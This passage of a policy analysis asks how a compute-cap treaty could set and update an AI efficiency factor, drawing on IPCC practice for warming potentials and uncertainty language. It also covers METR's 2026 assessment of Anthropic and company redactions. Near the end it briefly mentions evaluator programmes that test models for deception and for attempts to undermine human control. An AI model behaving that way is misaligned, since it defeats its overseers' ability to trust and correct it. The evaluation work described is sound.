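| Fifth assessment, 2013 | 28 | 2018 and 2022 | Reports under the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention, by the end of 2024 |
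| Sixth assessment, 2021 | 27.9 | Not yet | Nothing |

The methane value of 21 was about 12 years old when the first Kyoto period began in 2008, and 17 years old when it ended. By then the IPCC had raised the value to 25, so the treaty was counting methane at 84% of its current scientific value. The value of 25 began to apply to Kyoto targets six years after the IPCC published it, and to inventories after eight years. The later value of 28 became mandatory for every country 11 years after publication. It is still in force in December 2026, and the parties have agreed to consider by 2028 whether it needs updating.

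Most of the changes in the science were small compared with the uncertainty. The second assessment put the accuracy of its values at ±35%, or about 14 to 28 for methane, a range that includes every later value in the table. *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021) shows that the close match between the last two values is partly luck. The fifth assessment's unrounded figure was 28.5. Higher concentrations of greenhouse gases and new calculations of the heat that methane traps would have raised it to 35.2, but other corrections to the physics and chemistry brought it back down.

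A compute treaty could use a conversion factor in much the same way, keeping the cap fixed and multiplying each training run's FLOP by the improvement in efficiency since the treaty was signed. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run two years after signature would count for nine times its actual compute, which has the same effect as dividing the cap by nine. But a factor that was six years out of date, as methane's was in 2013, would undercount a run by a factor of 729.

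### Why governments accepted old values

Article 5.3 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) requires countries to use global warming potentials that the IPCC has accepted and the treaty parties have agreed on. The parties must review the values regularly, but a revision applies only to commitments they adopt afterwards.

This keeps a change in the science from putting a country in breach of its target. Suppose a government promises an 8% cut and plans its policies around it. A higher value for methane could put the country over its limit even if its emissions went to plan. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* compares this to "moving the net" after a player has kicked the ball. A new value could also have changed the income of projects that captured methane, because they earned tradable credits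 according to its GWP.

Keeping the old values also made national accounts comparable from year to year. On the 1995 values, New Zealand's emissions of the three main gases grew by 17.9% between 1990 and 2001. On the 2001 values, they grew by 17.4%. Using the old values for 1990 and the new ones for 2001 would have made the growth appear to be 21%. Governments that changed the values therefore had to recalculate their emissions for every year back to 1990, as several of them noted in the UNFCCC's *Synthesis of submissions from Parties on relevant methodological issues* (2008).

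Recalculation also explains why the delay did little harm. Changing from the 1995 values to those of 2007 raised the calculated combined emissions of countries with Kyoto targets by 2.3% for 1990 and 2.4% for 2008, according to the UNFCCC's *Impact of the choice of GWP in GHG emissions* (2010). The targets were percentage cuts from a base year, so an error of almost the same size in both years nearly cancelled out. A compute cap has no base year, so a similar error would not cancel out.

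The case for stable targets does apply to AI. A training run that is lawful when it begins should not become unlawful partway through because the cap has fallen. A treaty could prevent this by applying the cap in force on the day a run starts. With g = 3, a developer could then finish a four-month run with about 1.4 times the compute allowed by the new cap. Inspectors would have to check that developers did not keep old runs open indefinitely to avoid later cuts.

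### Two decisions about one number

Methane's values are in tables inside the scientific chapters and their appendices, which governments accept as a whole rather than approve line by line. The treaty parties then make a separate decision that cites the exact table. Their 2011 decision, for example, cites one column of a table in the errata to the fourth assessment. The parties can also leave out a value, as they did when they adopted the fifth assessment's table but excluded its separate figure for methane from fossil fuels.

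This arrangement separates the finding from the obligation. When the IPCC revises a value, the parties' duties don't automatically change, and they can accept the new science while still using the old value. An estimate of g could enter a treaty the same way, but because more would be at stake, governments might start disputing tables in the chapters too.

The Paris Agreement's rules require countries to use the GWPs from the IPCC's fifth assessment, or those from a later assessment "as agreed upon" by the parties. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute describes this as an agreement to update the values as the IPCC releases them, but the wording requires the parties to agree to each update. Governments have never let new GWPs take effect automatically, although the changes are small. They would probably be more reluctant to let a compute cap change automatically.

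### Guidelines for counting, and a database for the details

The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories writes the guidelines for estimating national emissions, which countries must do before they can convert them. The Panel adopts the overview chapter of each Task Force report section by section and accepts the technical chapters as a whole. Article 5.2 of the Kyoto Protocol made the methods binding in the same way as the GWPs. If a country did not use them, the protocol provided for adjustments to its figures.

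These guidelines also took years to become law. The IPCC completed a new edition in 2006. Negotiators were still revising the treaty's reporting rules to incorporate it in 2010 and aimed for countries to use it regularly from 2015, according to the UNFCCC's *Documentation to facilitate negotiations among Parties* (2010).

Some details, such as emission factors, change too often for this procedure. An emission factor is the amount of gas that a unit of activity releases, such as the kilograms of methane a dairy cow produces in a year. The IPCC keeps a public database of these factors, and an editorial board of experts adds new ones between reports. The IPCC's rules class such databases as supporting material, which governments do not accept, approve or adopt. A country can take a factor from the database, but it is responsible for showing that the factor suits its own conditions. Under the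 Kyoto Protocol, teams of experts from other countries review the inventories.

An AI body could divide its own counting rules similarly. Guidelines would settle which kinds of computation count as training, such as whether to include later refinement. A database would hold technical figures for each type of chip. Inspectors need such figures because they may have to estimate a run's compute from its equipment:

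training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × running time

For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 60 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35%, they perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cap were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, whether the run was legal could depend on one entry in the database. The treaty should therefore let a developer replace the standard figure with its own measurements, provided that inspectors can check them.

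### What the IPCC left to governments

The 1992 UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not give a temperature at which danger begins. The IPCC presented its 1995 synthesis as information relevant to interpreting this aim (UNFCCC, 2001), but did not define the danger itself. In 2001 it explained that science could inform decisions about what counts as dangerous, but that this was a value judgement for governments and societies to make. An IPCC chart used colours that deepened from white to red as warming increased, without a line to mark where the risk became unacceptable.

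People can agree on the effects of 2°C of warming and still disagree about whether to accept them. A low-lying island may lose its territory, while a large, rich country may expect to adapt. More research can clarify each country's losses, but it can't establish how much one country's losses should count against another's costs.

The treaty parties did not formally agree on a 2°C limit on warming until 2010, 18 years after the convention, and they added the 1.5°C aim in 2015. A compute treaty could not leave its central judgement open for so long, because developers would keep training more capable models in the meantime.

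### Which parts of a compute threshold experts could set

A compute cap combines an estimate of efficiency, a forecast of what models will be able to do, and a decision about tolerable risk. In the formula for a falling cap, C ÷ g^t, g is the estimate of efficiency. The forecast and the decision about risk determine C. C is the amount of compute at which the chance of producing a forbidden capability, using the methods available when the treaty begins, reaches the highest level governments will tolerate.

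Experts could set g, much as they set the values of GWPs. But choosing which tests to use and what period to measure resembles choosing between a 20-year and a 100-year time horizon for methane. Experts could publish g under several definitions, and the parties could choose one when they write the treaty, before they know which will suit their own companies.

Experts would also make the forecast behind C, but it is less certain because nobody can measure a model that does not exist yet. They could give a probability for each amount of compute. Suppose they judge that 10^24 FLOP has a 1% chance of producing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that 10^25 FLOP has a 10% chance. Using the same forecast, governments willing to accept a 10% chance would set C ten times higher than governments willing to accept only 1%.

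Choosing between 1% and 10% and deciding which capabilities to forbid are political decisions, because they require weighing possible deaths against the benefits of better models. The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. If experts published only a finished cap, they would be making these decisions for governments, and few readers would notice. The parties should therefore state the forbidden capabilities and the tolerated probability in the treaty. Those decisions would then be open to challenge, and a government that disliked the cap would have to say whether it disputed the evidence or wanted to accept more risk.

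Separating the parts would also speed up updates, because some need revising less often than others. Governments could reconsider tolerable risk every few years, while experts updated g and the forecast more frequently. If the treaty divided the cap by g each year, even an outdated estimate of g would cause limited error. Suppose the treaty used 3 for five years when the true value was 4. The cap would end up about 4.2 times too high, whereas a fixed cap would be 1,024 times too high.

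Governments would still have to decide how much power to give the experts. They could let a new value of g take effect without a vote if it stayed within limits set in the treaty, say between 2 and 5, and require a political decision for any value outside that range. The EU has given its executive, the European Commission, the power to amend the EU's compute threshold. An international body would find it harder to get such a power, since governments have kept the final say even over methane's global warming potential.

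## Stating uncertainty: climate sensitivity and AI algorithmic efficiency

If experts set the yearly factor g in a compute treaty, they will have to tell governments how sure they are of it. The IPCC has used calibrated language for decades to state its certainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its experience shows how much evidence a word like "likely" needs, and the published estimates of algorithmic efficiency do not yet provide that much.

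### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. One of them, confidence, expresses how sound a finding is. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They place the finding on a three-by-three grid using these ratings, then translate its position into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. This takes judgement, and two teams could reasonably give different levels to the same position. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other number.

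Likelihood does express a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should use the more precise term. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors must not use it to mean that they don't know.

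If authors understand a quantity poorly, they should give only the evidence and agreement ratings, for example "limited evidence, low agreement". If they know the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they can usually add a level of confidence. If they can give a range, they should also give its likelihood if possible. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to words when there is enough information. They also want authors to describe the extremes, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it would do enough damage.

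The note is ambiguous about whether authors may give a likelihood for a finding in which they have less than high confidence, which matters for AI. Its detailed criteria allow a likelihood only when confidence is "high" or "very high". But it also says that authors needn't print the confidence level beside a likelihood when confidence is that high, which implies that they may give a likelihood at lower confidence if they state the level.

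Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and that new estimates tend to stay too close to old ones. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the team's discussion.

The IPCC kept this guidance for its sixth assessment. It does not seem to have published a replacement for the seventh, although it scheduled the first expert review of the new physical science report for 10 August to 2 October 2026. The vocabulary has also spread to other fields. Kause (2022) notes that the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity has its own calibrated language.

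### Climate sensitivity in 2013 and 2021

The fifth and sixth assessments described climate sensitivity as follows.

| | Fifth assessment, 2013 | Sixth assessment, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | 3°C |
| Likely range | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5–4°C |
| Outer limits | Extremely unlikely below 1°C, very unlikely above 6°C | Very likely between 2°C and 5°C |

The likely range in 2013 matched the range that a committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney gave in 1979, and it was wider than the IPCC's 2007 range, which started at 2°C. Researchers had begun to calculate sensitivity from the warming and ocean heating observed so far, and some of them got low values, while other methods gave higher ones. The IPCC lowered the bottom of the range and declined to name a best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed.

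The disagreement had shrunk by 2021, partly because researchers had worked out that the oceans were warming unevenly, in a pattern that temporarily favoured low clouds, which reflect sunlight. Recent warming therefore understated what would eventually happen, and the low values lost much of their support. Satellite records and detailed simulations had also shown more clearly that changes in clouds add to warming overall. The Sixth Assessment Report estimated that this work had roughly halved the uncertainty about the effect of clouds. Evidence from the last ice age counted against very high values, because a planet that sensitive should have cooled more than it did.

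Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined these lines of evidence in 2020 and got a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C. Their reasoning follows a standard rule of probability. If S is the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are independent pieces of evidence, then

probability of S given all the evidence ∝ P(S) × P(E₁ given S) × P(E₂ given S) × P(E₃ given S)

Suppose climate sensitivities of 3°C and 6°C start out equally plausible, and each of three pieces of evidence is twice as probable if the true value is 3°C as if it is 6°C. Together, the three make 6°C an eighth as plausible as 3°C. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence don't share errors. That is roughly true here, since a fault in a cloud satellite has no effect on a sediment core from the ice age.

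Even these authors departed from the strict version of the guidance by giving 5°C as the upper limit of the "very likely" range with only medium confidence.

### What readers take the words to mean

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the vocabulary on 223 volunteers in 2009. They showed them sentences from the IPCC's 2007 reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's definitions, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Many took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. The definitions helped little, but numbers in the sentence helped more.

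In 2012 the same researchers repeated the test on a representative sample of more than 500 American adults. People's interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but printed numbers improved the answers regardless of those views. A 2014 study tested nearly 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Adding numbers raised the share of answers within the IPCC's definitions from about a quarter to about 40%.

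Most answers were still wrong when readers could see the numbers, so printing the numbers is only a partial remedy. The participants were members of the public. A delegate who has attended several approval sessions probably knows what "likely" means, but a minister reading the summary may not. Future Earth's 2014 article *Medium confusion* questioned whether the vocabulary always made things clearer.

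An author who writes "likely" has already committed to a probability of at least 66%. Some scientists might object that a printed number looks more precise than the evidence behind it, but printing the figure only shows readers what the author has already claimed. Numbers may matter even more for AI than for climate. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people read the same likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, and some of the outcomes a compute cap is meant to prevent are extreme.

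Authors have also used the scales unevenly. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and found that the working groups had handled uncertainty differently in 2007. It also found that the group on impacts had given "high confidence" to vague statements with little support, including one that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. Authors can easily assign high confidence to a vague statement because almost no outcome would contradict it.

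The 2010 guidance was partly a response to that review, but the working groups still differed in how they stated uncertainty. In 2017, Katharine Mach, who helped write the guidance, and her colleagues found that the physical science group had used likelihood much more in the fifth assessment than the other two groups, which relied mainly on confidence. An AI body with one subject and one team of authors could avoid some of this inconsistency, but it would still have to decide when its evidence justified a probability.

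### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to estimate g is to pick a level of performance, find the smallest training run that reached it each year, and see how quickly the compute fell. Usually only a few models are suitable, so the estimate can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of Grok 4 and GPT-5, which performed about equally well, although GPT-5 came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

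Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics to get a steadier answer. This was the joint work by Epoch AI and the MIT group FutureTech. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The error in those predictions is called the loss. Their main model was, in slightly simplified notation,

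loss = A ÷ (N·e^(pt))^α + B ÷ (D·e^(qt))^β

N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data and t is time in years. A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as N and D grow. The terms with p and q make a model from a later year behave as if it were larger and trained on more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate p + q, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (p + q) years.

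Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model. The one they preferred gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their abstract rounds this to about 8 months, with an interval of around 5 to 14. A halving time of T months converts to a yearly factor by the formula

g = 2^(12/T)

The rounded figures give a g of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The unrounded figures give 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, so rounding by half a month lowers the top of the range by 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, gives the same estimate as "2-6x per year".

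The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the preferred model. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the halving time hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or yearly factors of 1.6 to 256. Epoch AI now gives the study's interval as 1.5 to 64 per year, recalculated with updated data.

The method has deeper problems. Developers adopted better techniques and larger computers at the same time, so statistics cannot easily separate their effects. The model also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower for this reason. Dividing the exponential rate by nine would reduce a g of 2.8 to about 1.1. In any case, the 2024 estimate is best treated as history, because its data end in 2023 and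 it leaves out all the refinement that models receive after the first phase of training.

### Later estimates

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the efficiency gains by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than multiplying the separate gains would predict.

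The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of that gain came from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and data.

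That is a long extrapolation, because according to Epoch AI the experiments on the older design used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the models of interest used around 10^22 or more. If the pattern holds, though, g depends on scale, and a developer working with little compute would have seen much slower progress than one at the frontier. The rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of new models improves by about 63% a year compared with the old design, and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

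A treaty could remove part of this ambiguity by measuring algorithmic progress from the methods in use on the day it takes effect. Progress would still depend on scale, so a cap on compute could change the rate of progress it is based on. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced word prediction with tests of ability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score C for each model. They then assumed that

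C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three families of four models each, all from Meta. The families gave g values of 5, 4 and 20, and the range was 1 to 50 after allowing for error in each. They also assumed that progress was equally fast at every scale because they had too little data to test this, so the study can't settle the question that Gundlach and colleagues raised.

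Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the periods they compared are about 19 months apart, so g is about 3.5 a year. On a mathematics test the factor was 11, which makes g about 4.4.

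| Estimate | Performance held constant | Evidence | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | 179 models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | One broad test | 809 models, 2022–2025 | 3.5, shared progress only |

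A compute cap has to hold against the most efficient developer, so measuring only the progress that developers share is too narrow. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that reached a fixed, low score. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

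Those figures seem to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found slow progress at small scales. Distillation may explain some of the difference. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute that went into the large model. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A cap would not end distillation, because developers could still use the outputs of models trained before the treaty.

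### Signs of a faster rate in 2026

None of the studies in the table covers 2026, and the pace may have changed. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

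This doesn't mean that g is seven times higher, because loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, and OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase. Kaplan also points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. But the acceleration is large enough to make an average over 2012–2023 a poor guide to 2027. Companies could report much more from their private records.

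Better data may account for much of the recent progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compared improvements in data since 2019 with improvements in model design and found that data contributed more. Patel and Han cautioned against concluding that work on model design mattered little. For a cap, the total matters more than the cause, since either kind of improvement lets a developer do more with the same FLOP. The cause does matter for forecasting, because gains from data may spread between companies, or run out, at a different speed from gains in model design.

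### A calibrated sentence and its problems

An AI body might be tempted to summarise the four studies like this:

> The training compute needed to reach a given AI capability has *likely* fallen by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

All four central estimates fall within that range, so the sentence looks safe. But it is vague about dates, so a reader in 2027 would assume it covered the present.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies are not independent. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of three of them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI is an author of two, including the only one without Thompson. Jean-Stanislas Denain worked on both the 2025 estimate from Epoch AI and METR's analysis of the OpenAI data. The research groups also use some of the same records of models and their compute. These overlaps don't suggest bad work, and Gundlach and colleagues criticised an estimate that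 one of them had helped to produce. But the evidence from four overlapping studies can't be multiplied together like the evidence from clouds and ice ages, since a mistake in the shared records could affect several studies at once.

The studies also measure different things. Two hold word prediction constant and two use tests of ability, and a model can improve more at one than at the other. Wider reviews mix even more kinds of measurement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the 2024 estimate with a figure of about 3 for the falling cost of running models, because the two rates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures, with halving times of 8, 6 and about 7.5 months, and argues that they match by coincidence. Two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model. The second argument is better for a treaty's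 purposes, because a model that is cheaper to run may have needed just as much compute to train.

New estimates may also be close to 3 because that figure is familiar, an effect Mastrandrea and colleagues warned about. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic once used 3 as an informal estimate for progress in post-training, a different quantity, and gave no reasoning for it.

The hardest word to defend is "likely", which would require at least a 66% probability that g lies between 2 and 6. No study calculates that probability. The post from Epoch AI, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, gives a best guess of 10 when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Those numbers fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a probability of about 24% for a value between 2 and 6. The IPCC would call that "unlikely". The same post lists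 a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher with a median of 16. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, quotes a range of 3 to 60.

The evidence supports something more like this:

> The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2012 and early 2025 (*high confidence*). Central estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 2-fold to 16-fold, depending on the measure of performance and the scale of training (*limited evidence, low agreement*).

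Some authors would rate the evidence as "medium", given the number of models. Either way, governments can see from the ratings that the direction is settled but the size is not. A treaty still needs one value. The choice depends partly on which error governments fear more, so the experts should not build it into a best estimate without saying so.

The range could narrow if researchers repeated the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with far more compute, and if teams with no connection to Epoch AI or MIT built their own records of models. But climate sensitivity stayed essentially the same during the 42 years scientists took to narrow Charney's range, whereas g can change before researchers agree on its value for the previous year. Every value should therefore be published with the years it covers.

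Until the evidence improves, an AI body could survey experts formally, which the IPCC's guidance allows. Each expert would privately give a median and a range for g over the coming year, using a definition fixed in advance. The body would then publish the full spread of answers, along with the average probability that g exceeds each of 3, 5 and 10. It could also check the forecasts against later measurements and give more weight to the most accurate experts.

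## Confidential evidence: METR's assessment of Anthropic, 2026

Most published estimates of algorithmic efficiency rely on released models and outsiders' estimates of the compute behind them, but the companies know the real figures. In 2026 Anthropic let the non-profit evaluator METR examine some of its internal records, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A review body that relied on such work would have newer and better data, but governments would have to approve a number they couldn't check.

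### What IPCC authors may cite

Annex 2 of the IPCC's procedures tells authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but must judge the quality themselves. Blogs and personal communications are not acceptable. The IPCC allows unpublished material if the authors can fully justify including it and if experts and reviewers can access it. During the expert review, if reviewers can't find cited material in the published literature, the co-chairs should provide it on request. Drafts are confidential until the report is finished, when the IPCC puts them on its website.

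These rules let people who distrust the authors check their work. The false claim about Himalayan glaciers in the fourth assessment came from a report by the conservation group WWF rather than a journal article. Critics could expose the error because they could trace its source. Few delegates read the studies behind a summary, but they know a hostile expert could read them.

Publication delays matter more in AI than in climate science. With g = 3, a nine-month wait between a study's last data and its journal publication would loosen a cap by a factor of 2.3. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them, so even a study published immediately can miss the most advanced ones. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, a week in which the cap would loosen by about 2%.

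### How METR reached its estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also saw forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

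The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Notes titled *Epoch AI* describe the company's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

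That interval covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

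METR also drew on evidence the public can't see to reach its overall judgement of "about twice". The team was not unanimous, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times faster at their work.

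None of these figures is an estimate of g. In the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, the yearly rise in a developer's capability score depends on two things, the yearly growth in its training compute (c) and g:

yearly rise in score = k × ln(c × g)

If the score rises twice as fast while c stays the same, the product c × g is squared. Starting from c = 4 and g = 3, the product goes from 12 to 144, so g becomes 36. If the score rises only 1.3 times as fast, g becomes about 6, and if it rises three times as fast, g becomes 432. The last figure is hard to believe, and the formula may not hold when progress changes so abruptly. But the calculation shows that METR's public conclusion is not enough to derive a usable value of g for a treaty.

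### What Anthropic redacted

METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress inside Anthropic but could not describe them publicly. Its table of such evidence also lists key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A treaty body would want the estimates of algorithmic progress more than anything else in the assessment.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on similar grounds. The argument has some force for a compute cap. If every developer could learn the best company's methods from a report, publishing it would raise the g it was meant to measure. But a yearly factor reveals much less than a method does, because rivals could learn from it how far behind they were but not how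 to catch up.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Releasing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, but ambiguous evidence like this benefits most from wider review.

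Readers can still check some of the evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* publishes scores for released models, with error ranges, and found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. METR's baseline period began at about that time, so METR may have found a second acceleration, though the two indexes are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that 2026 brought a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely, but outsiders can't test them.

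METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. A treaty body would need a legal right to finish such a check.

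### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

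Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

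The central estimate was below 2, so the public sentence in August wasn't plainly false, but it left out the uncertainty. Calibrated language would have made the uncertainty harder to omit, because authors would have had to state how likely it was that the true figure exceeded 2. Governments approving a sentence about g would face the same problem if only the company and a few evaluators knew how close the estimate was to a legal limit.

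### Who may redact or delay

The terms of access changed quickly in 2026, and they differ between companies.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, published in October | The company's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of acceleration, August to October | Records and interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
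| METR staff working at Anthropic, announced in October | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced in November | A scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The terms in the first row come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The three had agreed to the review before Anthropic's October announcement and expected different terms in future.

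Under the October arrangement, six METR employees got Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A review of a compute cap would need that information.

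OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it is unlikely to produce an estimate of g.

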